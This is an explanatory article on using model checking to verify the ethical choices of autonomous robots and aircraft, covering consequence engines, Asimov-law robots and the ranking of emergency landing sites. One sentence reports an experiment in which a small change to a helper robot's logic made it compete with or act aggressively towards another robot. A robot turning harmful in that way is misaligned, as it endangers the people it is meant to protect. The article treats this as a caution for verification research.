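# Checking whether an autonomous system's actions are morally permissible: model checking and rational verification

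## What model checking does and what it means to check an action morally

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to establish whether a computer system behaves as its designers require. Model checking is an automatic form of it. A program takes a finite description of the system and a requirement written in logic, such as that a circuit never gets stuck, and searches through everything the system could do for a violation. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis independently in France, founded the field in the early 1980s, and many hardware and software companies now use the method. Researchers in machine ethics, which aims to build moral considerations into machines, have since used it to check whether a robot, a car or an aircraft could do something morally wrong, and sometimes whether only one of the actions open to it is right.

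### A model small enough to check by hand

Suppose a hospital robot carrying medicine to a ward comes up behind a patient walking slowly down a narrow corridor. A model checker works on a system model of this situation, which consists of a finite set of states (five are enough here), the transitions between them, and labels that record which basic facts hold in each state.

| State | Situation | Possible next states |
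|---|---|---|
| Approach | The robot nears the patient | Waiting |
| Waiting | The robot stands behind the patient | Waiting, Delivered |
| Passing | The robot squeezes past the patient | Delivered, Collision |
| Delivered | The medicine is on the ward | Delivered |
| Collision | The robot has knocked the patient over | Collision |

The robot's program has only one rule for this situation, which is to wait, so Approach leads only to Waiting. The table includes Passing because the robot is physically able to pass, but no state leads there under this program. From Waiting, the robot keeps waiting if the patient stays in the corridor, and delivers the medicine if the patient turns off into a room. The model doesn't assign probabilities to these two possibilities.

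A run is one complete course of events that the model allows. One run is Approach, Waiting, Delivered, with Delivered repeating forever because runs by convention never end. Each longer wait gives another run, and there is also a run in which the wait never ends, so five states produce infinitely many runs. Ordinary testing tries some of them, but model checking can cover them all because the number of states is finite.

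Computer scientists state requirements about runs in temporal logic, a language with tenses that Amir Pnueli brought into the study of programs. Its main operators are G ("always") and F ("eventually"), and the sign ¬ means "not". The robot's designers might want G¬collision, that a collision never happens, and F delivered, that the medicine arrives at some point. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) call properties like G¬collision safety properties and properties like F delivered liveness properties. The checker has to decide whether M ⊨ φ, which means that the property φ holds on every run of the model M from the starting state.

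Both properties are easy to check by working backwards. For G¬collision, the check starts with the set of states in which a collision has happened, which here contains only Collision, and keeps adding any state that has at least one transition into the set. This adds Passing. No state leads to Passing, so the set stops growing. Approach is outside the set, so no run from Approach can reach a collision and the property holds.

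For F delivered, the checker starts with a set containing only Delivered and adds any state whose transitions all lead into the set. It can't add Waiting, which has a transition back to itself, or Passing, which may lead to Collision. The set never grows, so Approach stays outside it and the property fails. The checker then returns a counterexample, which is a run that violates the property. In this run, the robot goes from Approach to Waiting and stays there forever. According to Clarke, some people use model checkers only for the counterexamples. This one is useful because it shows that the designers forgot to specify what the robot should do about a patient who doesn't move.

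The search itself is quick, but the model can be very large. For one widely used temporal logic, the search time grows in proportion to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. Ten such robots moving independently have 5¹⁰ combined states, nearly ten million, and each additional robot multiplies that number by five. Clarke and colleagues describe this state explosion as the major problem of the field. Listing the states one by one may work for systems with about a million of them. Compact symbolic representations have handled more than 10¹²⁰ states in systems with a regular structure, but there are good theoretical reasons to think that no technique can avoid the explosion in the worst case.

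### What a positive result covers

The proof that the robot never hits anyone is about five rows of a table, and whether it also holds for the real robot depends on how the table relates to the robot. If the model includes every transition of the real system, perhaps with some extra ones, then any property that holds on all runs of the model also holds for the system. The extra transitions can cause false alarms, which are counterexamples that could not happen in reality. Engineers can derive an exact model of a computer chip from its design, but no one can do the same for a corridor with people in it. In the table a waiting robot is harmless, but a real patient might step backwards and fall over it, and the proof does not cover that case if the modeller did not think of it.

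A checker can also work on the actual program, which avoids the errors that can arise in writing a separate model of the code. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, used a tool that executes an agent's real code down every branch. The program still receives input from the outside world through its sensors, so they gave it every combination of inputs it could receive, without assuming anything about which combinations are likely. The resulting guarantee covers what the agent decides, but not what happens afterwards.

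Even so, the method finds real faults. In one case, a satellite has drifted off its path because of a broken fuel line and has to return. The researchers tried to prove that it would always get back, but failed because a request to move elsewhere, if it arrived during the recovery, could make the satellite try to go to two places at once.

The property φ may also be the wrong one to prove. Engineers use "verification" for checking that they built the system as specified and "validation" for checking that they specified the right system. *The difference between verification and validation* (2010), which began as guidance for a NASA facility devoted to both tasks, draws the distinction in those terms. Model checking is verification. If the hospital also cares that its robots do not frighten people, a proof of G¬collision is still sound, but the requirement is incomplete. Software can check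 automatically whether a set of requirements is consistent, but Clarke and colleagues report no consensus on what would make one complete.

Validating a moral requirement is harder still, because there is no customer who can confirm that it is the right one. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes one proposal, an ethical Turing test. Testers give the same dilemmas to the machine and to an ethicist, and the machine passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's. This would catch gross mistakes in φ, but it would also carry over any mistakes the ethicist makes. Where ethicists disagree, the result would depend on which one the testers chose.

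### Permissible, obligatory and forbidden

An action is forbidden if morality rules it out. It is permissible if it is not forbidden, and obligatory if failing to do it is forbidden. Most of what people do in a day is permissible without being obligatory. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, studies how such statements relate to one another.

Temporal logic alone does not contain moral notions such as obligation. *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) illustrates this with a self-driving car. That the car will change lanes, that it can, that it sees to it that it does, and that it ought to are four separate claims, and none automatically implies another. Something that is always true is true now, but something that ought to be true may be false, because agents sometimes break their obligations. A search through a system's runs can establish what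 will happen and what could happen, but someone has to supply a moral judgement to determine what ought to happen.

One way to include moral judgements in a model is to label the actions. Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, modelled an unmanned aircraft moving past obstacles to take-off. They labelled each action as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, deleted the transitions that involved forbidden actions, and used a model checker to answer six questions, such as whether the aircraft could still take off on some run. With 40 obstacles, the answers took between 52 and 116 milliseconds. The modellers supplied the moral judgements, such as that turning right towards an obstacle is forbidden, and the search found a route that respects them.

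Alternatively the judgement can go into the property. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, extended principles for judging single actions to whole plans. Each principle becomes a formula, and a plan is permissible under the principle if the formula is true of it. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) gives a simple example, the rule that no action in a plan may be intrinsically bad:

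φ = ¬Bad(a) for every action a in the plan.

This formula does not account for consequences, and a utilitarian would write a very different one. The same procedure can check either formula, so it is useful to people with different moral views, but it cannot be used to decide which view is right. Someone still has to specify which actions count as bad.

Two further terms make it easier to compare cases. They are working definitions adopted here, not standard vocabulary. Let φ be the moral requirement, the property that stands for what morality demands in the situation. An available action is *adequate* if φ holds on every run under consideration after it. An adequate action is *necessary* if no available alternative is adequate. In symbols, let Mₐ be the model in which the agent takes action a at the moment of choice:

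- a is adequate if Mₐ ⊨ φ;
- a is necessary if Mₐ ⊨ φ and, for every other available action b, M_b ⊭ φ.

Adequacy is close to Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's notion of an action guaranteeing a statement. They treat an action as the set of futures that remain possible once the agent has taken it, and the action guarantees a statement if the statement is true in all of those futures. To define obligation, they also give each future a numerical value. An action is optimal if no other action beats it whatever the other agents do, and the agent ought to bring about whatever all its optimal actions guarantee. The agent is permitted to bring something about if it has no obligation to bring about the opposite.

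Even if φ captures every moral requirement, we can equate adequate actions with permissible ones and necessary actions with obligatory ones only under a morality that allows no risk. A single bad run, however unlikely, makes an action inadequate, yet most people think it is permissible to drive to the shops despite the small risk of an accident.

### Testing the options one at a time

In the corridor example, suppose φ is G¬collision and the robot can choose between waiting and squeezing past instead of following the fixed rule. A checker can find the adequate actions by running one search per option. The earlier check showed that waiting satisfies φ. To test squeezing past, we connect Approach to Passing and repeat the backward search. The set now grows from Collision to Passing to Approach, and the checker returns the counterexample Approach, Passing, Collision. Waiting is adequate and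 the only alternative is not, so waiting is necessary.

Now suppose a service lift takes the robot straight from Approach to Delivered. The lift is also adequate, so neither taking it nor waiting is necessary any longer. The robot must not squeeze past, but φ gives no reason to prefer the lift to waiting. The choice has to rest on something else, such as speed or a nurse's decision. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, describe a program that compares candidate actions against a list of ethical properties and reports that the ethical model is underdetermined when two actions tie. They object to breaking such ties arbitrarily because this would make the choice look more ethically certain than it is.

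If the ward needs the medicine urgently, φ should require both G¬collision and F delivered. Waiting then fails because the patient may never move, so taking the lift becomes necessary. The verdict has now changed twice, once because of a new option and once because of a stricter requirement. Such changes can easily overturn a claim that an action is necessary. If a modeller overlooks an option, a merely adequate action can easily look like the only choice, though the omission cannot make a harmful action look adequate. Overlooking a run is more dangerous because it can make a harmful action pass the check.

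Then the lift breaks down. Waiting may leave the ward without its medicine and squeezing past may injure the patient, so no available action is adequate. The checker returns "no" for every action, which doesn't help the system choose between them. The system can only make the least-bad choice, the action that ranks best on some stated moral ordering.

Drechsler and Plump rank actions by giving each property a priority. The program compares how many properties each action violates at the highest priority, then at the next, and so on. At the first level where two actions differ, the one with fewer violations ranks higher, so no number of violations at lower levels can outweigh one at a higher level. In their main example, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth would endanger a life, which has priority 100, while lying would violate truthfulness, which has priority 50, so the program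 selects the lie. This requires no special exception for lies that save lives, and the program still records the lie as a violation. Designers can also mark a property as hard, which excludes any action that violates it as long as some alternative violates no hard property.

We can apply this ordering to the corridor by giving avoiding collisions priority 100 and delivering the medicine priority 50. Each option leads to several runs, so we also have to decide which runs to compare. On the worst runs, waiting fails to deliver the medicine, while squeezing past both injures the patient and fails to deliver it, so waiting is less bad. On the best runs, both options deliver the medicine without harm, so they tie. Neither comparison uses probabilities, because the model has none, yet many people would want the robot to try squeezing past if it went wrong only once in a million attempts. Choosing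 which runs to compare is therefore a moral decision, although it looks like a technical one.

Drechsler and Plump's program compares actions using a list, supplied as input, of what each action would violate. It does not search runs, and Drechsler and Plump only sketch how to extend the comparison to sequences of events. They say that even a flawless comparison can give the wrong outcome if the predictions that go into it are wrong.

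Model checking can also verify how a system chooses between actions. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), the checker proved roughly that if the robot selects an action with a predicted bad outcome, all its other actions have that predicted outcome too. This guarantees that the robot chooses a least bad action, which makes sense as a requirement even when no action is adequate.

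One could instead relax the requirement that φ hold on every run. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that a car on an open road can hardly ever guarantee by its current action that it will avoid a collision over a long period. They therefore consider a weaker obligation, to refrain from deliberately ensuring a collision, and leave moment-to-moment avoidance to a faster low-level controller. The car can meet this obligation. But I doubt many hospitals would accept it, because in the corridor it would not rule out squeezing past, which makes a collision possible but not certain.

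### Agents that act for reasons

The checks described so far cover only what the robot does. Fisher and colleagues think that for systems that decide for themselves, it is often vital to know why as well, so they work with belief-desire-intention agents. These are programs that store their beliefs, their long-term goals and the goals they are currently pursuing as explicit data, along with rules for getting from one to another. In one example from Fisher and colleagues, an agent that has the goal of eating and believes it has money but no food adopts the goal of going to the shop, buys food, goes home, eats, and records the belief that it has eaten.

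Since beliefs and intentions are there in the program, formulas can refer to them. Write B for "the agent believes" and I for "the agent intends". Fisher and colleagues propose the following requirement, where ψ is any goal:

B(ψ → F bad) → ¬I ψ.

If the agent believes that achieving ψ would eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend ψ. An agent with false beliefs can satisfy this condition and still do harm. This is accepted because the aim is to distinguish a machine that knowingly creates a danger from one that does so out of ignorance, much as people do when they judge each other. The distinction is real, but it does not protect a patient who is harmed because the agent was mistaken. The accuracy of the agent's beliefs is left to a separate analysis.

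A machine can behave well without reasoning about ethics. In 2006 the philosopher James Moor proposed four classes of ethical agent, which *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets out with his examples. Ethical-impact agents have moral effects but no ethical machinery, like the robot camel jockeys in Qatar that replaced enslaved children. Implicit ethical agents avoid wrongdoing because their programmers designed them to. A cash machine, for example, pays out the right amount but has no representation of honesty. Explicit ethical agents represent ethical principles and work out what follows from them, much as a chess program represents the board and works out the legal moves. Full ethical agents can make moral judgements and justify them, and have consciousness and free will, as people do.

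What needs checking depends on whether the agent is an implicit or explicit ethical agent. The robot with the fixed rule to wait is implicit, so the only thing to check is whether its behaviour satisfies φ. If the robot instead has φ and a moral ordering in its own program, and compares waiting, taking the lift and squeezing past at run time, it is explicit, and the comparison needs checking too. Beliefs and goals alone do not make an agent explicit in Moor's sense, since the agent that goes shopping for food has both but does no ethical reasoning.

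So far, the patient could do anything, and every possible run counted. Waiting failed because in one run the patient stands in the corridor for ever, but a patient who wants to get back to bed will not do that. Rational verification considers only the runs that arise when the agents act rationally on their preferences, usually at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. This is why the definition of an adequate action refers to the runs "under consideration". Once the run with the endless wait is excluded, waiting becomes adequate even when the medicine is urgent, and taking the lift, if it is working again, is no longer necessary. The verdict then depends on whether the model is right about what the patient wants and will do. It could be wrong about a confused patient, who may stand in the corridor for an hour.

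## A robot that steers people away from a hole

The 2015 proof about choosing a least bad action concerned a program that had already run on real robots. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) designed the original program so that a robot could put itself at risk to protect someone else.

Suppose a robot and a person are both heading for a hole, and only the robot can sense it. Before the robot moves, a component called the consequence engine simulates each action the robot could take. It then scores the result for the robot and for the person, giving 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for falling into the hole.

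| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The robot passes the hole, the person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person, who doesn't fall |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, the person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action with the lowest score for the person. Here, that means moving ahead and right and bumping into them.

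If φ only requires that the person stays out of the hole, the bump is the only adequate action in the table, so it is necessary. If φ also rules out collisions, no action is adequate and the bump is the least-bad choice. In both cases, the verdict depends on the engine's prediction being correct, because the engine simulates only one future for each action.

### One person, then two

The team tested the idea with e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, and a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. One e-puck had the consequence engine, and another represented the person. The second robot drove straight at the hole, which it could not sense, but it swerved if it came close to an obstacle, so the robot with the engine could save it by getting in its way.

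Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible moves, each ten seconds ahead. It assumed that the stand-in would keep going in a straight line. This was never quite true, but each new round of simulation corrected the error by starting from fresh positions. Because there were 30 moves to compare, the team replaced the short rule with a numerical formula that combined a pull towards the robot's own goal with a stronger pull towards anyone in danger.

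The robot avoided the hole in every run when it was alone. With one stand-in present, it saved the stand-in every time. The team then added a second stand-in at the same distance from the hole as the first. Over 33 runs, the robot saved at least one of them about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gives the counts: only one saved in 16 runs, both in three, and neither in 14.

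The 14 failures are odd because the robot clearly had time to save one of the stand-ins. Videos of the runs showed it setting off towards one, switching to the other almost at once, and reaching neither in time. Winfield calls this dithering. The successes depended on luck, since no two runs started exactly the same way and sometimes the engine happened to detect one danger before the other.

Winfield and colleagues decided not to add a rule for choosing between the two because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it. That makes sense if the rule must decide whose life matters more, but the robot could have done much better without deciding that, by picking either stand-in and sticking with it. A commenter on Winfield's post quoted a passage from Isaac Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn* in which robots choose at random between equal harms and then don't hesitate. Drechsler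 and Plump's objection to arbitrary tie-breaking seems weak when the alternative is that both people fall.

### The engine rewritten for a model checker

Thirty-three runs can't show what the robot would do in every case, so in 2015 Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Alan Winfield rewrote the engine in Java so that their model checker, which executes Java programs, could search it. They describe this work in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*.

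The new engine works by two operating rules. Under the first, it asks a simulator what each available action would lead to and attaches the answers to the action, for example "person: hole" or "robot: collision". Under the second, it filters the actions using a priority order over the kinds of actor involved. Here people come first and the robot second. For each kind of actor h, the engine adds up the severity scores of the predicted outcomes and keeps only the actions with the lowest total:

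keep(h, A) = {a ∈ A : S_h(a) ≤ S_h(b) for every b ∈ A}.

A is the set of actions still under consideration, and S_h(a) is the total severity for h if the robot takes action a. The engine applies the filter for people to all available actions, then the filter for the robot to those that remain. If several actions pass both filters, a separate part of the program picks the one that brings the robot closest to its goal.

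The following case uses the 2014 scores and is small enough to work out by hand. A person is walking towards the hole. The robot can stand still, block the person from the near side, or block the person from the far side, where the robot will slip into the hole after the collision.

| Action | Total for people | Total for robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 10 | 0 |
| Block from near side | 4 | 4 |
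| Block from far side | 4 | 4 + 10 = 14 |

The lowest total for people is 4, so the first filter removes standing still. Of the two actions left, blocking from the far side has the higher total for the robot, so the second filter removes it and the robot blocks the person from the near side.

Now suppose an obstacle is in the way on the near side. The first filter leaves only blocking from the far side, so the robot sacrifices itself. An engine that added the two columns would choose standing still (10) over blocking (18) and let the person fall. The priority order prevents this. A weighted sum, which the 2014 robot used, can also prevent it if the weights are right.

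The engine still adds up the scores within each kind of actor, though, so the scores contain a moral judgement about how many small harms equal a large one. Bumping into three people scores 12 and letting one person fall scores 10, so the engine would let someone fall to spare three others a low-speed bump. This case never came up because the experiments had at most two people in them. But the 2014 team suggested 10 as the score for a fatal outcome, and hardly anyone would accept a death to prevent three bumps. Drechsler and Plump's method of comparing the most serious violations first would avoid this result.

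### What happened on the grid

A real arena has infinitely many positions, so the 2015 team replaced it with a five-by-five grid. The hole is in the centre, and the robot and two people start in a column along one side. At each step the robot can travel in a straight line to any square, and each person has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

The checker proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that nobody falls into the hole, because on some runs somebody does. In one such run, person 2 is a step away from the hole, which lies between person 2 and the robot, so the robot can't reach person 2 in a straight line without falling in first.

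The team then tried a weaker property. Whenever the robot believes that person 1 is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never afterwards believes that person 1 has fallen. The checker proved this property, and the same property for person 2, even though the robot should have to abandon one of them if both walk towards the hole at once. In the model, the hole blocked the path to person 2 whenever this happened. The property requires a rescue only when there is a safe path, so it remains true even when person 2 falls.

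To find out how often that happens, the team exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. In the model, Person 1 never falls, while Person 2 falls with probability 0.71875.

The cause is the robot's first move. Neither person has taken a step yet, so the engine predicts no danger to them, and every move that is safe for the robot passes both filters. The hole prevents the robot from reaching the goal in one move, so it always goes to the square nearest the goal that it can reach safely, which is a far corner. By the time the people start walking, the robot is well placed to help person 1 but on the wrong side of the hole to help person 2. If the program chose at random between equally good squares, the two people would presumably share the risk.

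Each of the robot's decisions follows the priority order, but the engine evaluates only one action ahead, so it can't detect when a harmless move now will leave the robot with no good move later. Dennis and colleagues list this among the engine's limitations. The model checker could find the problem because it examines whole runs.

The figure of 23/32 is correct for the grid but does not predict well what happens with the real robots. At least one person is safe in every run on the grid, but in only 58% of runs in the laboratory. Both are safe in about 28% of runs on the grid and 9% in the laboratory. The grid robot can cross the board in a single step and the people move on the toss of a coin, while the e-pucks in the laboratory drove steadily towards the hole.

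### Checking the engine by itself

A different model of the surroundings might have given different results, so the team also checked the engine without modelling any particular surroundings. Their test environment offers four abstract actions, each of which may or may not lead to each of four outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision and the robot in a collision. The checker went through all 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations, since each of the four actions has 16 possible sets of outcomes.

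This search produced the least-bad guarantee mentioned earlier: the engine selects an action with a predicted fall only if every alternative has one too. Under the 2014 scores, an action that puts a person in the hole scores at least 10 for people and any other action scores at most 4, so the first filter would always select an action without a fall over one with a fall. The checker also proved a similar property for the robot. If the selected action puts the robot in the hole, every alternative either does the same or harms a person, by a fall or a collision.

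These proofs don't depend on the shape of the arena or on how people walk, so they apply wherever the same engine runs. But they cover only how the engine ranks the predictions it receives. If the simulator predicts that a person will stop at the edge and the person keeps walking, the engine may keep the robot still, and the person falls even though both properties hold. The properties also hold when the predictions are perfect but every action ends with someone in the hole, and they hold throughout the grid runs in which person 2 falls.

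The priority order could also be wrong. Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) describes an experiment in which Winfield's colleague Dieter Vanderelst set up one robot to help a second robot, which stood in for a person. A very simple change to the helper's logic made it compete with the other robot or behave aggressively towards it. A model checker could prove that the changed robot follows its priority order, just as it could for the helpful one.

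### Asimov's laws as a test code

By 2019 the researchers had a richer set of rules and a closer link between the robot's program and the model they checked. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues used Asimov's three laws of robotics, from a 1942 short story. A robot may not injure a person or, through inaction, allow a person to come to harm. It must obey people's orders unless this conflicts with the first law, and protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two. The researchers chose these laws because they are simple and well known, and did not recommend them as a code for real robots.

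The robot has an ethical layer between the part that proposes tasks and the part that carries them out. The layer simulates each proposed task. If all of them leave the person too close to danger, it adds three more that each send the robot to a point where it can step into the person's path. It then compares the tasks law by law, first on how far the person stays from danger, then on how well the robot carries out any order, and then on how far the robot itself stays from danger. Further rules about waiting time and walking distance break any remaining ties.

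Small differences do not count if both tasks are good enough. If the threshold for danger to the person is 1.5 metres, for example, a task that keeps the person two metres from danger is no worse under the first law than one that keeps them three metres away. Bremner and colleagues point out that these thresholds are part of the robot's ethics. If the designers raise the threshold for danger to the robot, the robot becomes more likely to protect itself.

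The experiments used two small humanoid NAO robots, one of which played a person. The arena contained a dangerous object and a safe one. When the ethical robot's own goal was the dangerous object, it went to the safe one instead, but it went to the dangerous object when the "person" ordered it to. When the "person" walked towards the danger, the robot left its route and blocked the way. It did this even if it had been ordered to go somewhere else, and carried out the order afterwards. All of this behaviour follows Asimov's laws, though an owner might object that the second law lets a careless order send the robot into danger.

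As in 2015, the team checked the decision-making component separately, but this time software extracted the model from the robot's Python code. Bremner and colleagues explain that an accurate model had been difficult to extract from the 2014 program because the ethical reasoning was mixed in with the rest of the code. The checker then tried every possible result of comparing two tasks. It proved that the robot never selects a task that is worse than the alternative under the first law, and that it selects a task that is worse under the second or third law only if the alternative is worse under a higher law. The model had 1,192 states, and each of the three proofs took less than a minute.

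With three tasks, the team stopped the checker after a week. Part of the problem was that the test environment included comparisons that make no sense, such as task 1 being safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. No task is then the best and the program selects nothing, so an attempt to prove that the robot always ends up with a task quickly produced a spurious counterexample. The team then excluded circular comparisons, justifying this with informal arguments about distances, and the three proofs succeeded in 64 to 76 hours each. The model now had 1,708,076 states, more than 1,400 times as many as with two tasks.

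Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks enough for the search, because the layer adds three when it plans a rescue. In the rescue experiments, however, the robot compared five tasks: the three blocking points and the two objects. The result may well hold for five tasks, since the code compares them in pairs, but the search did not cover that case.

They believe theirs is the first formally verified ethical robot, though a footnote restricts this to a simple laboratory scenario. Five years later, two members of the team, Dennis and Fisher, wrote in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) that the check showed that the program followed the chosen ethical preferences, but not whether those preferences matched the values of the people concerned.

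### Where verification of robots stands in 2026

These experiments are between seven and twelve years old. In both laboratories, a camera system gave the robot everyone's position, and the researchers specified in advance what was dangerous. A robot in a hospital or on a street has to work out both from its own sensors, often with neural networks, and this has since become the hardest part.

Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) review the field in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, drawing on a 2024 workshop that Dennis and Fisher took part in. They find the clearest successes in places like closed factories and warehouses, where engineers can limit what the robot will meet. Most systems described as operating in the real world also work under similar restrictions. The field is still far from being able to make equally strong claims about systems in open and changing surroundings.

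Perception is one of the main reasons. Researchers can verify some properties of a neural network on its own, but turning these results into a guarantee about the whole robot remains an open problem. Correct perception is often hard even to define, because the importance of an error depends on what the machine does next. A car that mistakes a give-way sign for a stop sign stops unnecessarily, but if it mistakes the sign for a 30 mph limit, it may drive into traffic. Farrell and colleagues also describe a system that mistakes a person in an advertisement on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. A consequence engine that received this information could rank its options perfectly and still make the car brake unnecessarily.

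Newer projects face a mismatch like the one between the grid and the e-pucks, and engineers call it the reality gap. In one project in the review, developers of a robotic arm for catching space debris wrote 20 formal requirements and checked them with proofs, simulations and tests on a physical arm. Some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the limits of the hardware.

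Researchers still often check one component at a time, as the 2015 and 2019 teams did, but they now try to connect the components by stating what each one assumes and what it guarantees. Each component's assumptions have to follow from the guarantees of the others. The consequence engine, for example, assumes accurate predictions and guarantees a least bad choice, so some other component has to guarantee that the predictions are accurate. Different components can then have different kinds of evidence. For a robot that hands table legs to a human worker, one team combined model checking, simulated tests and physical experiments, and used the results of each to improve the others. According to Farrell and colleagues, how to combine such evidence into a single convincing argument that a robot is safe is an unsolved problem.

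They also want shared test cases, common terminology and standard templates for evidence within ten years. In ten to twenty years, they hope for languages for specifying the assumptions and guarantees of components, and for automatic ways to produce monitors that check a robot's behaviour while it runs. They expect broad acceptance by regulators, and certified systems that combine neural networks with explicit reasoning, to take more than twenty years.

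## An unmanned aircraft choosing where to make an emergency landing

The consequence engine only had to put people's safety ahead of the robot's. An aircraft running out of fuel may have to weigh harm to people, animals, property and itself. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) gives an unmanned aircraft a ranking of such harms and uses a model checker to check whether its program follows the ranking.

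Some of the same researchers had already verified that an unmanned aircraft obeys the Rules of the Air, which tell pilots, for example, to turn right when two aircraft meet head-on. Regulators also assume that a human pilot will not use the aircraft to commit murder and will break a rule to save a life. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes a first prototype that makes part of this assumption explicit, so that a regulator could check it. Its scenarios come from conversations with a former Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot.

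### Ranking the harms

An *ethical principle*, written E*p*, means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow *p* to be false. For example, *p* might be "no person comes to harm". An *ethical policy* is a finite set of principles, ranked by how grave it is to violate each one. Two principles may share a rank, but every pair must be comparable. The aircraft's general policy has four principles. Harming people is the gravest violation, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property.

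A program can't apply "do not harm people" until someone specifies what counts as harm. Moving ten metres to the left may hit someone when the aircraft is on the ground, but not when it is in the air. So the designers list concrete principles for each phase of flight and number them, giving higher numbers to more serious violations. The first three rows below come from the 2013 prototype, and the 2016 study also included an empty field.

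| Landing site | Principles at risk, with rank |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty field | None |

Like Drechsler and Plump's program, the aircraft's program compares the number of violations rank by rank, starting with the gravest. It chooses the power-line field over the field with people because the power-line field has fewer violations at rank 5, even though it puts four principles at risk and the field with people only two. The road has as many violations as the power-line field at rank 4 but fewer at rank 3, so the program chooses the road.

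*Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, by Dennis and Slavkovik, summarises the rule as preferring violations of lower priority and, where the priorities are the same, the plan with the fewest violations. Read literally, this summary can give a different result from the full rule. Suppose one landing violates principles of ranks 4 and 3, and another violates principles of ranks 4, 2 and 1. The second is better under the full rule because it violates nothing at rank 3, but the first is better under the summary because it has two violations rather than three.

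The rule counts the principles a landing would violate, regardless of how many people it would harm. Landing in a field with one walker and landing in a field with a music festival each violate the principle about people once, so the rule provides no basis for choosing the first field.

The concrete ranks also depart from the general policy, which treats damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property. In the table, damage to the aircraft comes last. There may be a good reason, since a power cut can hurt people, but the designers would have to explain it. A proof that the program follows the concrete ranks does not show that those ranks express the general policy.

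### Fifteen combinations of sites

In the landing scenario, the aircraft receives a low-fuel alert and can't find a safe place to land, so it asks a planner for options. Four sites give fifteen possible combinations, leaving out the case with no site at all. Applying the rule to the ranks above gives these choices:

| Sites available | Choice | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field, with or without others | Empty field | 8 |
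| Road, but no empty field | Road | 4 |
| Power-line field, but no road or empty field | Power-line field | 2 |
| Only the field with people | Field with people | 1 |

If the moral requirement φ is that the landing violates no principle, the empty field is the only adequate choice, so it is necessary whenever it is available. In the other seven combinations, no site is adequate and the aircraft makes the least-bad choice, which in the last row is landing among people.

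In 2024, Dennis and Fisher retold the case using only the four general principles. The road and the field with power lines then each violate only the principle about property, so they tie. The sites and the comparison are the same as before, but in two of the fifteen combinations the policy no longer picks the road.

### Why the aircraft reasons about ethics only in emergencies

The aircraft uses its policy only when it has no plan for its goal, or has tried one that doesn't seem to be working. In normal flight it follows plans that its programmers wrote in advance. The team assumed that these plans are ethical because formal verification had shown that they obey the Rules of the Air.

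Designers can examine a fixed set of plans before the aircraft takes off. Dennis and Slavkovik think this is clearly the better approach where possible, because it allows assurances about what the machine will do. But nobody can examine a plan before takeoff if software generates it during an emergency, so the aircraft has to assess that plan in flight.

In another of the 2013 scenarios, an intruder approaches head-on. The aircraft turns right, as the rules require, but the intruder stays on a collision course. The aircraft's only programmed plan has failed, so it requests other plans from the planner. It can turn left (breaking a rule of rank 2), return to base (risking a collision with an aircraft, rank 4), or make an emergency landing (risking the same collision and violating two lesser principles). It turns left, but the intruder matches the turn, so the aircraft returns to base.

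Under this arrangement, the aircraft considers breaking a rule only after following it has failed. A human pilot might see at once that turning right is dangerous, perhaps because there is a glider on that side, but the aircraft would turn right anyway and wait to see whether that worked. This falls short of the team's aim of a machine that, like a good pilot, would break a rule to save a life.

### What the model checker proved

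Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a 2021 talk, lists three ways in which the team varied the aircraft's situation.

In the first, they replaced the planner with a component that produced unnamed plans covering every combination of violated principles. The checker showed that the aircraft always selected the least unethical plan. In the second, they fixed the landing sites and their labels and varied which sites were available. The checker showed that the aircraft landed on the road only if no empty field was available, and it showed similar properties for the other sites. In the third, they varied whether each plan succeeded.

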